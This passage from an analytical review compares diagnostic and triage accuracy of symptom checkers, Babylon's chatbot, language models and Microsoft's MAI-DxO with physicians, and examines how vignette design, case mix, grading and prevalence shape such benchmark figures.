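The model's lead over the doctors in top-3 accuracy was largest on the nonspecific vignettes, but its precision and recall there were only about half theirs. It usually had the right disease somewhere on its list, but seldom at the top. That may be good enough for a tool that reminds a doctor of possibilities, but it would be a serious failing in one that sends patients to a particular clinic or treatment based on its first answer. A vague fever is just the kind of problem for which a patient might turn to such a tool. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge the weakness among the study's limitations, although a few paragraphs earlier they describe the model as superior to the doctors on every metric they chose.

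Even the precision figures depend on the design of the test. The specialists wrote the same number of vignettes for each of the 15 diseases, so each disease had a prevalence of 6.7%. The model's 20% on nonspecific cases is therefore three times what guessing would achieve. In an Indian clinic, a few of the 15 diseases would account for most fevers, so the share of the model's first answers that were correct could be considerably higher or lower, depending on how well it did on those diseases.

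## Symptom checkers and doctors tested on the same written cases

The fever study by Chishti and colleagues was a small test of software and doctors on the same written cases. The best-known comparison of this kind involves symptom checkers, websites and apps where members of the public enter their symptoms and get possible diagnoses, advice on urgency, or both.

The comparison began with *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (Semigran, Linder and colleagues, 2015), which tested 23 free checkers, but no doctors, on 45 vignettes. The cases came from sources such as teaching materials for health professionals and a medical reference website. Fifteen cases called for emergency care (such as a blood clot in the lung), 15 were ones for which an ordinary appointment was reasonable (such as an ear infection), and 15 were ones patients could manage themselves (such as a cold).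 The checkers listed the correct diagnosis first 34% of the time and in the top 20 only 58% of the time.

The symptom checkers gave the right triage advice in 57% of evaluations. They were right for 80% of the emergencies, 55% of the middle group and 33% of the self-care cases. Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-triage means recommending more urgent care. Since no category is more urgent than an emergency or less urgent than self-care, the checkers must have under-triaged 20% of the emergencies and over-triaged 67% of the self-care cases.

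*Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* describes a repeat of the test five years later with 22 checkers, which under-triaged more than 40% of the emergencies on average. Pairon, Philips and Verhoeven (2023), in *A scoping review on the use and usefulness of online symptom checkers*, found that triage accuracy had not improved markedly over the years, but that newer checkers were less cautious. A single accuracy figure would not have shown this change, which matters far more to patients than a few points of overall accuracy.

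### The same cases go to 234 physicians

In 2015 the researchers had no results from doctors on these cases. Comstock's news report, *BMJ: Symptom checkers get diagnosis right 34 percent of the time on average*, quotes them citing a general belief that physicians are right 85–90% of the time. They added that a visit to a doctor might be the wrong comparison, because people probably use checkers for quick guidance rather than a definitive diagnosis.

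A year later the group replaced the borrowed figure with its own measurement by giving the vignettes to doctors on Human Dx, an online platform where physicians submit diagnoses for written cases. Healio's *Physicians 'vastly outperform' online symptom checkers in diagnostic accuracy* (2016) reports that 234 physicians solved at least one vignette. About 90% had trained in internal medicine, and about half were still residents or fellows. HospiMedica's *Human Physicians Outperform Diagnostic Apps by Wide Margin* (2016) adds that at least 20 physicians solved each case.

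The physicians put the correct diagnosis first 72.1% of the time, compared with 34% for the symptom checkers, and in the top three 84.3% of the time, compared with 51.2%. The physicians did best on serious and uncommon conditions, and the checkers did best on minor and common ones. The checkers' figures are averages across products that varied widely in quality. Comstock reports that the best checker put the correct diagnosis first in 50% of cases, which would leave it 22 points behind the physicians.

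Healio also reports that the researchers said the physicians were wrong in about 15% of cases, similar to earlier estimates of diagnostic error. That 15% counts only the cases in which the correct diagnosis was missing from a list of three, so "doctors are 85% accurate" is a top-3 figure. The physicians' first choice was wrong 28% of the time.

The researchers acknowledged that the physicians, who were volunteers on one platform, Human Dx, may not represent the profession. One researcher also held equity in the company behind the platform.

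AJMC's *Physicians outperform online symptom checkers in diagnosis accuracy* describes the cases as containing the history and symptoms but no examination or test findings. This seems to describe an edited version, because most of the source vignettes had such findings. When Fukuzawa and colleagues reused the set, they excluded only 12 of the 45 cases for having neither examination nor test findings. The appendix to *Computer-assisted diagnosis*, a later paper from the same group, contains the original cases. The heart attack case ends with a diagnostic electrocardiogram, and the liver failure case includes blood results that nearly establish the diagnosis.

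The group removed laboratory and imaging results before trying the cases on ChatGPT, but some examination findings remained, reworded in lay language. In the appendicitis case, a doctor's finding of a tense, guarded abdomen became a parent's remark that "She won't let me touch her abdomen." Whether a benchmark tests "history alone" depends on these edits, so a developer who reuses the vignettes needs to know which version the doctors saw.

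### Babylon's claim to match doctors

In June 2018 the London company Babylon Health announced that its chatbot could give health advice on a par with doctors. The evidence was *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (2018), a paper by Babylon staff and several outside academics. In it, Razzaki, Baker and colleagues argued that Semigran's comparison was unfair because it had not adequately tested how doctors and checkers gather information. They therefore staged consultations in which general practitioners (GPs), some of them Babylon employees, played patients from 100 vignettes written by outside doctors. Seven other GPs, hired for the experiment, questioned these patients and wrote down their diagnoses and triage advice. The chatbot went through the same process.

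Every vignette described a condition that Babylon's system covered, so none involved skin disease, pregnancy or children. The doctors had to choose their diagnoses from the system's own list of conditions. The system's suggestions included the correct disease in 80.0% of cases, compared with an average of 83.9% for the doctors. Precision was 44.4% for the system and 43.6% for the doctors. Precision here means the share of listed diagnoses that were correct, so a low figure mostly reflects long lists. It does not measure the share of flagged patients who have a disease.

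An emergency physician from Harvard judged the lists without knowing which were the chatbot's. He was independent of Babylon, although the acknowledgements name him among the people who helped create the vignettes. He rated 83% of the chatbot's lists acceptable or better, against an average of 90% for the doctors' lists. Two of Babylon's own GPs gave the chatbot lower ratings. One rated it at 52%, against 84% for the doctors, and the other at 53%, against 71%.

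For triage, the judge set a range of acceptable urgency for each case. Razzaki and colleagues called advice "safe" if it was at least as urgent as the bottom of the range, and "appropriate" if it fell inside the range. The system's advice was safe more often than the doctors' (97.0% against 93.1%) and appropriate about as often (90.0% against 90.5%). The under-triage rate is 100% minus the safe rate, and the over-triage rate is the safe rate minus the appropriate rate. Three in-house GPs repeated the exercise with their own ranges.

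| Who set the acceptable range | Under-triage, system / doctors | Over-triage, system / doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | 3.0% / 6.9% | 7.0% / 2.6% |
| Babylon GP 1 | 10.0% / 10.8% | 16.0% / 5.7% |
| Babylon GP 2 | 19.0% / 24.7% | 6.0% / 3.8% |
| Babylon GP 3 | 10.0% / 12.9% | 9.0% / 3.5% |

Under all four answer keys, the system under-triaged less often than the doctors and over-triaged more often. That may be a sensible trade-off for a chatbot, but the phrase "equally appropriate" hides it. The table also shows that the doctors' under-triage rate ranges from 7% to 25% depending on who decided what was acceptable, although their advice was the same each time.

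Babylon also publicised a score of 81% on questions from the exam for trainee GPs. Postelnicu's *Researchers question Babylon claims that its system beat doctors at RCGP exam* reports that the average pass mark was 72%. The paper gives 13 correct out of 15 on one part and 27 out of 36 on another, and 81% is the average of those two percentages. The system got credit if the right answer was among its first three. A pass mark is the minimum for passing, so it doesn't show what doctors score.

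Enrico Coiera, a professor of medical informatics, published a detailed critique in *Paper Review* within days (Coiera, 2018). He objected that Babylon had tested the system only on diseases it knew, while the doctors could not skip the cases they found hard. He also noted that each doctor saw between 47 and 78 cases while the system was tested on 100, with no explanation of who saw which, and that there were no statistical tests. One of the seven doctors, Doctor B, did far worse than the others, and Coiera pointed out that without Doctor B the doctors' average beats the system on every diagnostic measure. That last point is correct, although the margin on precision is only 0.3 percentage points. Coiera also likened the study to testing an algorithm on its training data. That comparison is too strong, because Razzaki and colleagues state that they kept the test vignettes separate from those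 used in development.

Fraser, Coiera and Wong (2018) concluded in a letter to *The Lancet*, *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*, that the study gave no convincing evidence that the system could outperform doctors in any realistic situation, and that the system might do significantly worse. They noted that doctors, rather than patients, had entered the data.

Babylon's chief scientist, Saurabh Johri, replied in Digital Health's *Review says Babylon's AI claims lack 'convincing evidence'* (2018). He called the work a pilot that was not intended to show superiority over doctors in natural settings. He wrote that Doctor B was a registered GP who saw real patients, and that even without Doctor B the system performed much like Doctors A and D. He added that Semigran and colleagues had also tested each checker only on relevant vignettes. Their published counts are consistent with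 this. Testing all 19 checkers that offered diagnoses on all 45 cases would have produced 855 evaluations, but the paper reports 770.

Baker, Perov and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version two years later, *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors* (2020). They dropped the exam comparison, and in the abstract they described the system's safety as "comparable" to doctors', where the first version had described it as better. They also added a confidence interval for the doctors' average sensitivity, 76% to 92%. The interval for the system's 80 out of 100 is about 71% to 87%. The data are therefore compatible with the system being equal to doctors or clearly worse.

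### What the author of a vignette decides

Testing the tool and the doctors on the same vignettes solves two of the problems with figures borrowed from separate studies. Both get the same information and are scored against the same answer key, so neither can score higher because it had easier cases. This holds only if everyone sees the same cases, and Babylon's doctors did not.

Vignettes also separate reasoning from everything else that happens in a consultation, and researchers can rerun them on every new version of a tool without a wrong answer harming anyone. They are also useful for testing rare diseases. If a condition accounts for one visit in 10,000, a study in real clinics would need about 100,000 visits to collect ten cases. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, defend vignettes on similar grounds, as a preclinical stage for choosing which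 tools to test on users and then in clinical trials.

Whoever writes a set of test cases also decides how common each disease is in it, which largely determines the PPV. *Evaluating the use of red flags by online symptom checkers* had two people each enter 51 vignettes, 14 of them emergencies, into Ada, a widely used checker. Ada flagged 13 of the emergencies both times, and wrongly sent three of the other 37 cases to emergency care in one run and four in the other. Of its 33 emergency alerts across the two runs, 26 were right, a PPV of 79%. If only 2% of the people using the app had an emergency, rather than the 27% in the vignettes, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 17%.

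Razzaki and colleagues similarly recalculated the scores in their own study, weighting each vignette by how many people get the disease each year.

| | Every vignette counts equally | Weighted by how common the disease is |
|---|---|---|
| System, precision | 44.4% | 83.3% |
| Doctors' average, precision | 43.6% | 41.2% |
| System, sensitivity | 80.0% | 97.9% |
| Doctors' average, sensitivity | 83.9% | 85.3% |
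| Doctor A, sensitivity | 80.9% | 52.0% |

The system's precision nearly doubled although none of its answers changed. A handful of vignettes about very common diseases dominates the right-hand column, so its figures are not necessarily realistic. Doctor A lost 29 points mainly by missing the diagnosis in one of these vignettes. Razzaki and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn against reading the results as real-world accuracy. Weighting can correct the proportions of diseases in the set, but it cannot add the patients the set leaves out, such as those with two illnesses at once or none.

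Most vignettes also present a finished history written with hindsight, which can raise a tool's score. They tend to include only relevant complaints and details. When a vignette doesn't answer one of the checker's questions, clinicians entering the case use their medical judgment, while laypeople guess or ignore the question. Kopka and Feufel recommend having at least two people enter every case and instructing them to answer "not sure" when the vignette doesn't contain the answer.

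The answers used to score these cases are also less certain than they look. Imperial College London's *Clinical vignettes in benchmarking the performance of online symptom checkers* describes an experiment in which independent physicians worked out their own diagnoses and triage levels for an existing set of cases, and their opinions varied significantly from one group to another. Kopka and Feufel therefore want two panels of physicians to agree on each answer, and want the cases to come from real patients, in realistic proportions.

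### Ada, WebMD and ChatGPT with emergency patients

Hamish Fraser, first author on the *Lancet* letter, later led a study based on patients instead of vignettes. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* (Fraser, Crossland and colleagues, 2023) used data from 40 people who had described their symptoms to Ada on an iPad while waiting in a Rhode Island emergency department. An assistant who did not know the diagnoses entered the same information into WebMD's symptom checker and two versions of ChatGPT. Three emergency physicians who had never met the patients also worked from Ada's record. The reference standard was the diagnosis of the doctor who had seen the patient. Thirty cases had enough data for diagnosis and 37 for triage.

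| | Correct diagnosis first | Correct diagnosis in top three | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 30% | 63% | 14% | 24% |
| WebMD | 40% | 57% | 19% | 11% |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 40% | 63% | 41% | 0% |
| ChatGPT 4.0 | 33% | 50% | 22% | 3% |
| Three physicians, average | 47% | 69% | not measured | not measured |

The physicians' first diagnosis was correct for 47% of these patients, compared with 72% for the physicians who solved Semigran's vignettes. The two studies involved different doctors and diseases, so the 25-point gap doesn't measure how much vignettes inflate doctors' accuracy. But lower accuracy makes sense here, because the patients had supplied the information themselves, nobody had edited it, and the physicians could not ask questions. The treating doctors, whose diagnoses counted as correct, had also examined the patients and probably ordered tests.

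Many real patients leave an emergency department without a clear diagnosis, a problem that vignette writers can avoid. Fraser and colleagues excluded three patients for that reason. For six patients with chest pain, they accepted a heart attack or unstable angina as correct even if tests later ruled it out, because the purpose of the visit had been to rule out those conditions. This rule is defensible for a triage tool, but it means that a "correct" diagnosis was not always a disease the patient had.

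None of the differences in diagnosis between the tools and the physicians was statistically significant, but with 30 patients only a very large difference could have been. The triage results are more informative. ChatGPT 3.5 was among the best of the four tools at diagnosis but by far the worst at triage, under-triaging 15 of 37 patients. In some cases it correctly suggested a heart attack or a kidney infection but still did not recommend urgent care. It over-triaged no one, but it had few chances to, since hardly anyone in the sample could safely have stayed at home. The physicians' own triage accuracy cannot be used as a benchmark, because the correct answer was defined as the one that at least two of the three physicians agreed on.

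### Language models since ChatGPT

Those versions of ChatGPT are long out of date, but an earlier model showed the same gap between diagnosis and triage. Fraser and colleagues describe a test of GPT-3, the model from which ChatGPT was developed, on 48 vignettes. GPT-3 listed the right diagnosis among its top three in 88% of cases, compared with 54% for laypeople, but its triage advice was right in only 70% of cases, compared with 74% for laypeople.

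How researchers score a conversation also affects the result. The appendix to *Computer-assisted diagnosis* counts a ChatGPT reply as correct triage for a child with haemolytic uraemic syndrome, a dangerous complication of food poisoning, although the reply offered the paediatrician or an urgent care centre as alternatives to the emergency room. When ChatGPT was vague, the researchers asked how quickly to seek care, and sometimes whether to go to the emergency department. A patient who doesn't suspect an emergency might never ask these questions. The 45 cases and their answers have also been public since 2015, so they may be in the training data of a model trained on internet text.

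More recently, *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* tested a symptom checker on vignettes based on real patients whose triage errors were serious enough to be reported to the authorities. The checker's advice was accurate in 91% of these cases and safe in 94%, which implies under-triage in about 6% and over-triage in about 3%. The paper also cites a systematic review in which average triage accuracy was only moderate for symptom checkers, language models and laypeople, and varied most among the checkers. For diagnosis, a 2025 meta-analysis of 83 studies found no detectable difference between generative AI and physicians overall, though the AI did worse than expert physicians. In that meta-analysis, 76% of the studies were judged to be at high risk of bias.

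A comparison published in September 2026 favours the software much more strongly. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026) tested Doctorina, a commercial system built on several OpenAI models, against five specialists and three residents in Poland. Clinicians wrote 150 primary care cases in Polish, and a language model played the patient in a text conversation, revealing facts only when asked. Each physician handled 30 cases without reference materials in one session of about six hours, or roughly 12 minutes per case.

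Doctorina's main diagnosis was correct in 82.0% of cases and the physicians' in 57.0%, a difference of 25 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18 to 33). Reviewers rated 5% of Doctorina's plans for further tests poor or very poor, compared with 21% of the physicians'. The figures for initial treatment were 7% and 26%. Four general-purpose models, given little more than an instruction to pretend to be a doctor, also got the main diagnosis right more often than the physicians. Their accuracy ranged from 66.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 78.7% for Kimi K3. The difference between Kimi K3 and Doctorina was not statistically significant.

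A looser measure also gave credit if the main diagnosis was one of the alternatives that the case writers considered reasonable. On this measure, Doctorina scored 97.3% and the physicians 85.0%, but GPT-5.6-sol (82.0%) and Gemini (78.7%) fell behind the physicians. The original protocol called for top-3 accuracy, but the researchers substituted this measure afterwards because the reviewers' records did not contain a ranked list.

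The physicians did worse than Doctorina on the main diagnosis, by a gap too large to be explained by chance in the selection of cases, and a second run of Doctorina produced nearly the same gap. The size of the gap is less reliable, because several of the authors work for the company and the reviewers could see whether an answer came from Doctorina or a physician. The simulated patient also ran on o3, the same OpenAI model that Doctorina used for its doctor role, which may have made the conversation easier for Doctorina than for physicians typing under time pressure. In seven of the eight cases that all five AI systems got wrong, every physician who saw the case was also wrong. Nkansah and colleagues suggest that ambiguous answer keys may be one reason.

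The study improves on the case mix of its predecessors because the researchers chose diagnoses in proportion to their frequency in Polish health service data for 2024. But they left out visits recorded only as a symptom, such as an unexplained headache. Such visits are routine in primary care, and a tool that always names a disease would be wrong about many of them. The researchers also did not score triage, so there are no under-triage or over-triage rates for Doctorina, the general-purpose models or the physicians.

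## Microsoft's diagnostic system and the physicians it was compared with

Nkansah and colleagues chose diagnoses in proportion to how common they are. Microsoft did nearly the reverse when it tested MAI-DxO (the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator), a system that diagnoses cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The results appeared in *Science* in October 2026. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On 325 more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. Both physician scores are far below the figure of about 80% from outpatient clinics. They matter more for a physician benchmark than the system's lead, which news coverage concentrated on, as in Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’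 like a doctor* (2026).

### How a case unfolds

The NEJM cases are published teaching exercises in which a doctor reasons through a puzzling illness before learning the answer. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), the preprint that preceded the *Science* paper, turned 304 consecutive cases from 2017 to 2025 into an interactive test called SDBench. The player, who may be a physician or an AI system, first sees two or three sentences about the patient. The player can then ask about the history or examination, order a test, or give one final diagnosis, which ends the case.

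A language model acts as gatekeeper. It has the whole published case, including the diagnosis, but gives out a finding only when the player asks for it, and it refuses requests that don't name a specific test. If the real patient never had the test, the gatekeeper generates a plausible result. In early trials it returned "Not Available" instead, which gave players a clue that the patient's real doctors had not ordered that test.

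MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes a general-purpose language model play five doctors. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates it after each finding. Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them, while Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. Dr. Stewardship proposes cheaper alternatives and can veto expensive tests of little value. Dr. Checklist makes sure the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent. After a debate, the panel agrees on the next question, test or diagnosis.

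One published transcript concerns a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness, swelling, and thickened tissue around her heart and major blood vessels. MAI-DxO asked three rounds of questions before ordering any tests. Its leading diagnosis was at first IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that can scar the tissue around the kidneys and aorta. Her blood level of the antibody IgG4 was normal, so Erdheim-Chester disease, a very rare disorder of certain white blood cells, became the leading diagnosis. The system then ordered a biopsy of the tissue around a kidney and X-rays of the leg bones, and both results supported that diagnosis.

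The gatekeeper invented all three of those results. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged only eight as potentially problematic and concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis. But invented results are probably less misleading than real ones, because the gatekeeper supplies what the test would most likely have shown in a patient with the known disease, whereas a real biopsy needle sometimes misses the diseased tissue. The cleaner results help both physicians and software, but they give the most help to whoever orders the most tests.

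A second language model grades the final diagnosis against the published one on a scale from 1 to 5, and 4 or 5 counts as correct. A 4 means the core disease is right but a minor detail is missing, so treatment would hardly change. A diagnosis in the right general category with a major error about the cause or site gets a 3 and counts as wrong. In the 2025 version, the grader ran on o3, the same OpenAI model that ran the main version of MAI-DxO, so it could have been biased towards the system's answers. Microsoft's own physicians therefore regraded 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 of the human ones. They disagreed with the grader on five of the 112, and in four they thought the grade was too strict.

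SDBench also adds up what each diagnosis would have cost. A visit costs $300 and covers any number of consecutive questions until the player orders a test. Test prices come from the 2023 price list of a large American health system.

### What changed between 2025 and 2026

For the preprint, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They worked from a set of the 56 most recent cases and completed about 36 each, spending just under 12 minutes per case. Of their 764 diagnoses, 19.9% were correct, and the best physician scored 41%. The standard version of MAI-DxO diagnosed 84% of the same 56 cases correctly.

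These physicians could not use search engines, language models or other online sources, because the answers to the NEJM cases are on the internet. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out that they also had no colleagues or textbooks to consult. The 19.9% therefore measured how well generalists could diagnose some of the hardest cases in medicine from memory, whereas doctors at work can look things up.

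The *Science* study added physicians who could consult references. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. The system improved only slightly between the two versions, although Microsoft had replaced o3 with the newer GPT-5. Its advantage fell from "four times" the physicians' accuracy in 2025 to a little over twice in 2026, almost entirely because the physicians in the later comparison could use references.

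The 2026 costs in the table below come from DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese report on the *Science* paper. The 2025 physician figures cover the 56 recent cases, and the system figures cover all 304.

| NEJM cases | Accuracy | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 2025: physicians without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| 2025: o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| 2025: MAI-DxO with o3 | 81.9% | $4,735 |
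| 2025: MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| 2025: MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| 2026: physicians with references | 36% | $4,725 |
| 2026: GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| 2026: MAI-DxO with GPT-5 | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| 2026: MAI-DxO with GPT-5, on a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |

Microsoft AI's 2025 announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, compared the system's 85.5% accuracy with the physicians' result. The version that scored 85.5% runs several panels on each case and costs more than twice as much per case as the physicians did. The budget version, which scored 79.9%, supports the stronger claim because it was both more accurate and cheaper than the physicians.

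The table also shows that most of the lead over physicians comes from the underlying language model. GPT-5 alone scored 78.9%, and the panel of five added about four points. Weaker models gained more, and the average gain across the preprint's models was 11 points. With the strongest models, the panel mainly saved money. In one case, a patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Without the panel, o3's working diagnosis was antibiotic toxicity. It ordered a brain scan and other tests and got the final diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and got the diagnosis right for $795.

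The cost estimates are rough and leave out discomfort, delay and the risk of invasive procedures. A $2,241 work-up that includes a biopsy may therefore be worse for the patient than a more expensive one without a biopsy.

### A physician benchmark that runs from 22% to 84%

In a separate study, also published in *Science*, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested an OpenAI model on cases that included patients the hospital's emergency department had already treated (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026). Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model was correct or close to correct in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians. Together with the studies in earlier sections, these figures give the following range.

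| Cases | What the doctors had to go on | Doctors' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NEJM cases, 2026, no references | Short summary, then any question or test they asked for | 22% |
| NEJM cases, 2026, with references | The same, plus textbooks and online sources | 36% |
| SDBench emergency cases, 2026 | Short summary, then any question or test they asked for | 47% |
| Boston emergency patients, 2026 | Written patient information | 55% |
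| Semigran's 45 vignettes | A finished written case | 72% |
| Paley's emergency admissions | Patient in person, basic tests, old charts | 80–84% |
| Hampton's outpatients | Patient in person, referral letter | 82.5% |

The effect of case difficulty is clearest within SDBench, where physicians scored 36% on the NEJM cases and 47% on the emergency cases. The difference may be larger than 11 points, because EconoTimes gives only one physician figure for the emergency cases and does not specify whether those physicians had references. If they had none, their score should be compared with the 22% that physicians without references scored on the NEJM cases, and the difference is 25 points.

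MAI-DxO did slightly worse on the emergency cases than on the NEJM ones, and its lead over the physicians shrank from 47 points to 33. A likely reason is that the NEJM cases involve rarer diseases. A generalist may never see a patient with Erdheim-Chester disease, but a language model has been trained on the medical literature about it. A developer can therefore enlarge a tool's lead over doctors by testing it on rarer diseases.

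The low scores cannot be due only to working from text instead of a live patient, since the physicians who solved Semigran's vignettes also worked from text and got 72% right. But those vignettes included colds and ear infections, and they provided the relevant findings, which SDBench players have to think to ask for.

The SDBench physicians could order any scan or biopsy they liked, whereas Hampton's outpatient doctors made their diagnoses from a letter and a conversation. The 36% therefore reflects access to tests, and a developer who quotes it as a figure for history and examination alone makes the physicians look worse than they were. The physicians had this information available but did not necessarily use all of it. In 2025 they asked for an average of 6.6 findings from the history or examination and 7.2 tests per case, and those who spent more tended to be more accurate.

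Paley's study is the closest match for the SDBench emergency cases. The Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) describes these cases as data from American emergency admissions, and Paley's patients were also all sick enough to be admitted. Yet Paley's doctors scored 80–84%, while the doctors in Microsoft's study scored 47%. If the patients were roughly comparable, something other than case mix must account for much of the gap. Paley's doctors could see the patient and had a standard set of test results without having to ask for it. They may also have been marked more leniently. A physician who answers "heart failure" when the answer key lists an unusual cause for it would probably be marked wrong on SDBench. In Paley's study, the hospital chart might well list only "heart failure", and the same answer would count as correct.

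The answer key may be less reliable for the emergency cases than for the NEJM ones. On the benchmark's website, *SDBench*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues trace the emergency cases to MIMIC, a database of anonymised hospital records. According to PhysioNet, which hosts MIMIC, trained coders assign the diagnoses in the database's emergency department tables after discharge, for billing. If SDBench's answers rest on records like these, some of them may be wrong or impossible to work out from the case. But MAI-DxO matched 80% of the answers, so answers that were impossible to work out can explain at most 20 of the 53 percentage points that the physicians lost.

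No study has changed these factors one at a time, so nobody knows how much of the gap between 47% and 80% comes from the patients, the lack of face-to-face contact, the need to request each finding, or the grading. Microsoft could easily answer part of this question, because the grader has already scored every physician's answer from 1 to 5. Counting the 3s as correct would show how much of the gap is due to strict marking.

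### Why the study gives no positive predictive value

Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of the NEJM patients were healthy or had a harmless condition, and that they therefore could not measure false positive rates. This means a PPV cannot be calculated.

The 83% is the system's accuracy rather than a PPV. The system gave exactly one diagnosis per patient, so the share of its diagnoses that were correct equals the share of patients it diagnosed correctly. The figure applies to patients who were already known to have a disease and whose cases were considered interesting enough to publish.

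A PPV for one disease, obtained by treating everyone else in the set as free of it, would be based on too few patients. If one patient had Erdheim-Chester disease and the system diagnosed it in that patient and one other, the PPV would be 50%, calculated from two people. The comparison group would also be wrong, because it would consist of patients with other unusual diseases, whereas breathless patients in an ordinary clinic mostly have asthma, heart failure or a chest infection.

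Suppose a disease affects one patient in 100,000, and a tool detects 80% of cases but wrongly diagnoses the disease in one in 1,000 patients without it. Among a million patients, the tool would find eight of the ten who have the disease and wrongly diagnose about 1,000 others, for a PPV of 0.8%. On a benchmark of 304 cases, the expected number of false positives is about 0.3, so the tool would probably produce none. The benchmark is too small, and too unusual, to detect an error rate that would give a clinic far more false alarms than correct diagnoses.

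These false alarms would matter because confirming a rare disease can require an invasive test. Ordering a biopsy near the kidney after a few rounds of questions and blood tests is reasonable when the patient is certain to have a serious illness. Every patient had one in the 248 cases Microsoft used to refine MAI-DxO, so the system's instructions may have come to favour thorough investigation and unusual explanations.

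The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, but the grader still needs a diagnosis to compare each answer with. An accuracy of 80% does not show how often the system would diagnose a heart attack in someone with a strained chest muscle.

### The argument over generalists

Nori and colleagues defend the design mainly as an improvement on earlier evaluations, which gave a model the complete case and often a list of possible answers. Such evaluations can hide weaknesses such as settling on a diagnosis too early or ordering every available medical test. Models had also become so good at multiple-choice questions that the scores no longer distinguished between them. The researchers chose generalists because the cases come from so many branches of medicine, but they concede that in practice these doctors might refer the harder patients to specialists. They ask, without answering, whether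 a system that combines a generalist's range with a specialist's depth should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team.

Critics have focused on these two choices. The Stack asked of the 2025 version, "Finding zebras, not recognising horses?", a reference to the advice to medical students that hoofbeats usually mean horses. After the *Science* paper, 박 relayed an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that in real hospitals, specialists or teams handle such difficult diagnoses. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) raised the same point and added that the whole test was a simulation.

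The objection is a good one, because the 36% applies to a situation that hospitals try to avoid, in which a generalist has to diagnose a baffling case alone. The comparison is more relevant to remote or poorly equipped places with no specialist to call, which Nori and colleagues mention as possible settings for the system. Even there, a generalist's most important decision is often whether to refer the patient, and SDBench gives no credit for it. A physician who recognises that the woman with the thickened tissue needs a specialist centre, but can't name her disease, gets the same score as one who sends her home.

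Microsoft has addressed some of the criticism by adding the emergency cases and the physicians who could use references, but it still has not tested the system against specialists or teams. It also plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess in which real patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. DoNews reports that one aim is to see whether the system can help decide which emergency patients need attention first. If the study includes everyone who arrives, many patients will have nothing seriously wrong, and the researchers will be able to count false alarms by both the system and the physicians.

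## Questionnaires for knee pain, back pain and dizziness, scored against clinicians' own diagnoses

Every case in Microsoft's NEJM test came with a published diagnosis. Developers of questionnaires for joint pain or dizziness rarely have such a firm answer, and usually compare their tools' results with the diagnosis the clinician recorded in the patient's notes. *Evidence for Digital Health Tools Designed to Support the Triage* (Truong, Wrightson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 34 studies of tools for muscle, bone and joint conditions. Only 19 evaluated the tool's performance, most often by measuring its agreement with a clinician's diagnosis or triage advice. These studies reported accuracy ranging from 33% to 98%.

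Some of these tools do badly even by that standard. In one study in the review, the symptom checker Ada had a PPV of 37% for rheumatic disease. Its sensitivity of 43% and specificity of 64% imply that about 33% of the patients had such a disease, so a flagged patient was only slightly more likely to have one than the average patient in the study. A German questionnaire called Rheport had a PPV of 35% at an implied prevalence of 32%. Virtual Knee Doc, a website for knee injuries, had a sensitivity of 91%, but its false positive rate was 77%.

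Truong and colleagues recommend using only tools that are more accurate than flipping a coin. This standard is too low where one diagnosis is much more common than the others, as in most orthopaedic clinics.

### A knee model with a high PPV and a high false positive rate

Oosterhoff and colleagues worked with a Dutch district hospital that asks patients to fill in an online questionnaire before they see an orthopaedic surgeon. Over six months in 2020 they collected the answers of 1,172 adults with knee complaints, all referred by a general practitioner. After each consultation they took the diagnosis from the patient's record and classed it as osteoarthritis (66% of patients), ligament injury (18%) or other (16%). They trained five algorithms on 938 patients and tested them on the other 234. The best algorithm put 84% of the test patients in the right group.

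Always answering "osteoarthritis" would have been right for about 65% of them, so the questionnaire added 18 or 19 percentage points. That is a real gain, whereas the hip model of Siebelt and colleagues beat the same constant answer by only one point. But a rule based on age alone would have been a harder baseline to beat, because age was one of the most informative variables.

The published sensitivities and PPVs imply the following counts.

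| | Osteoarthritis | Ligament injury | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with this diagnosis | 153 | 35 | 46 |
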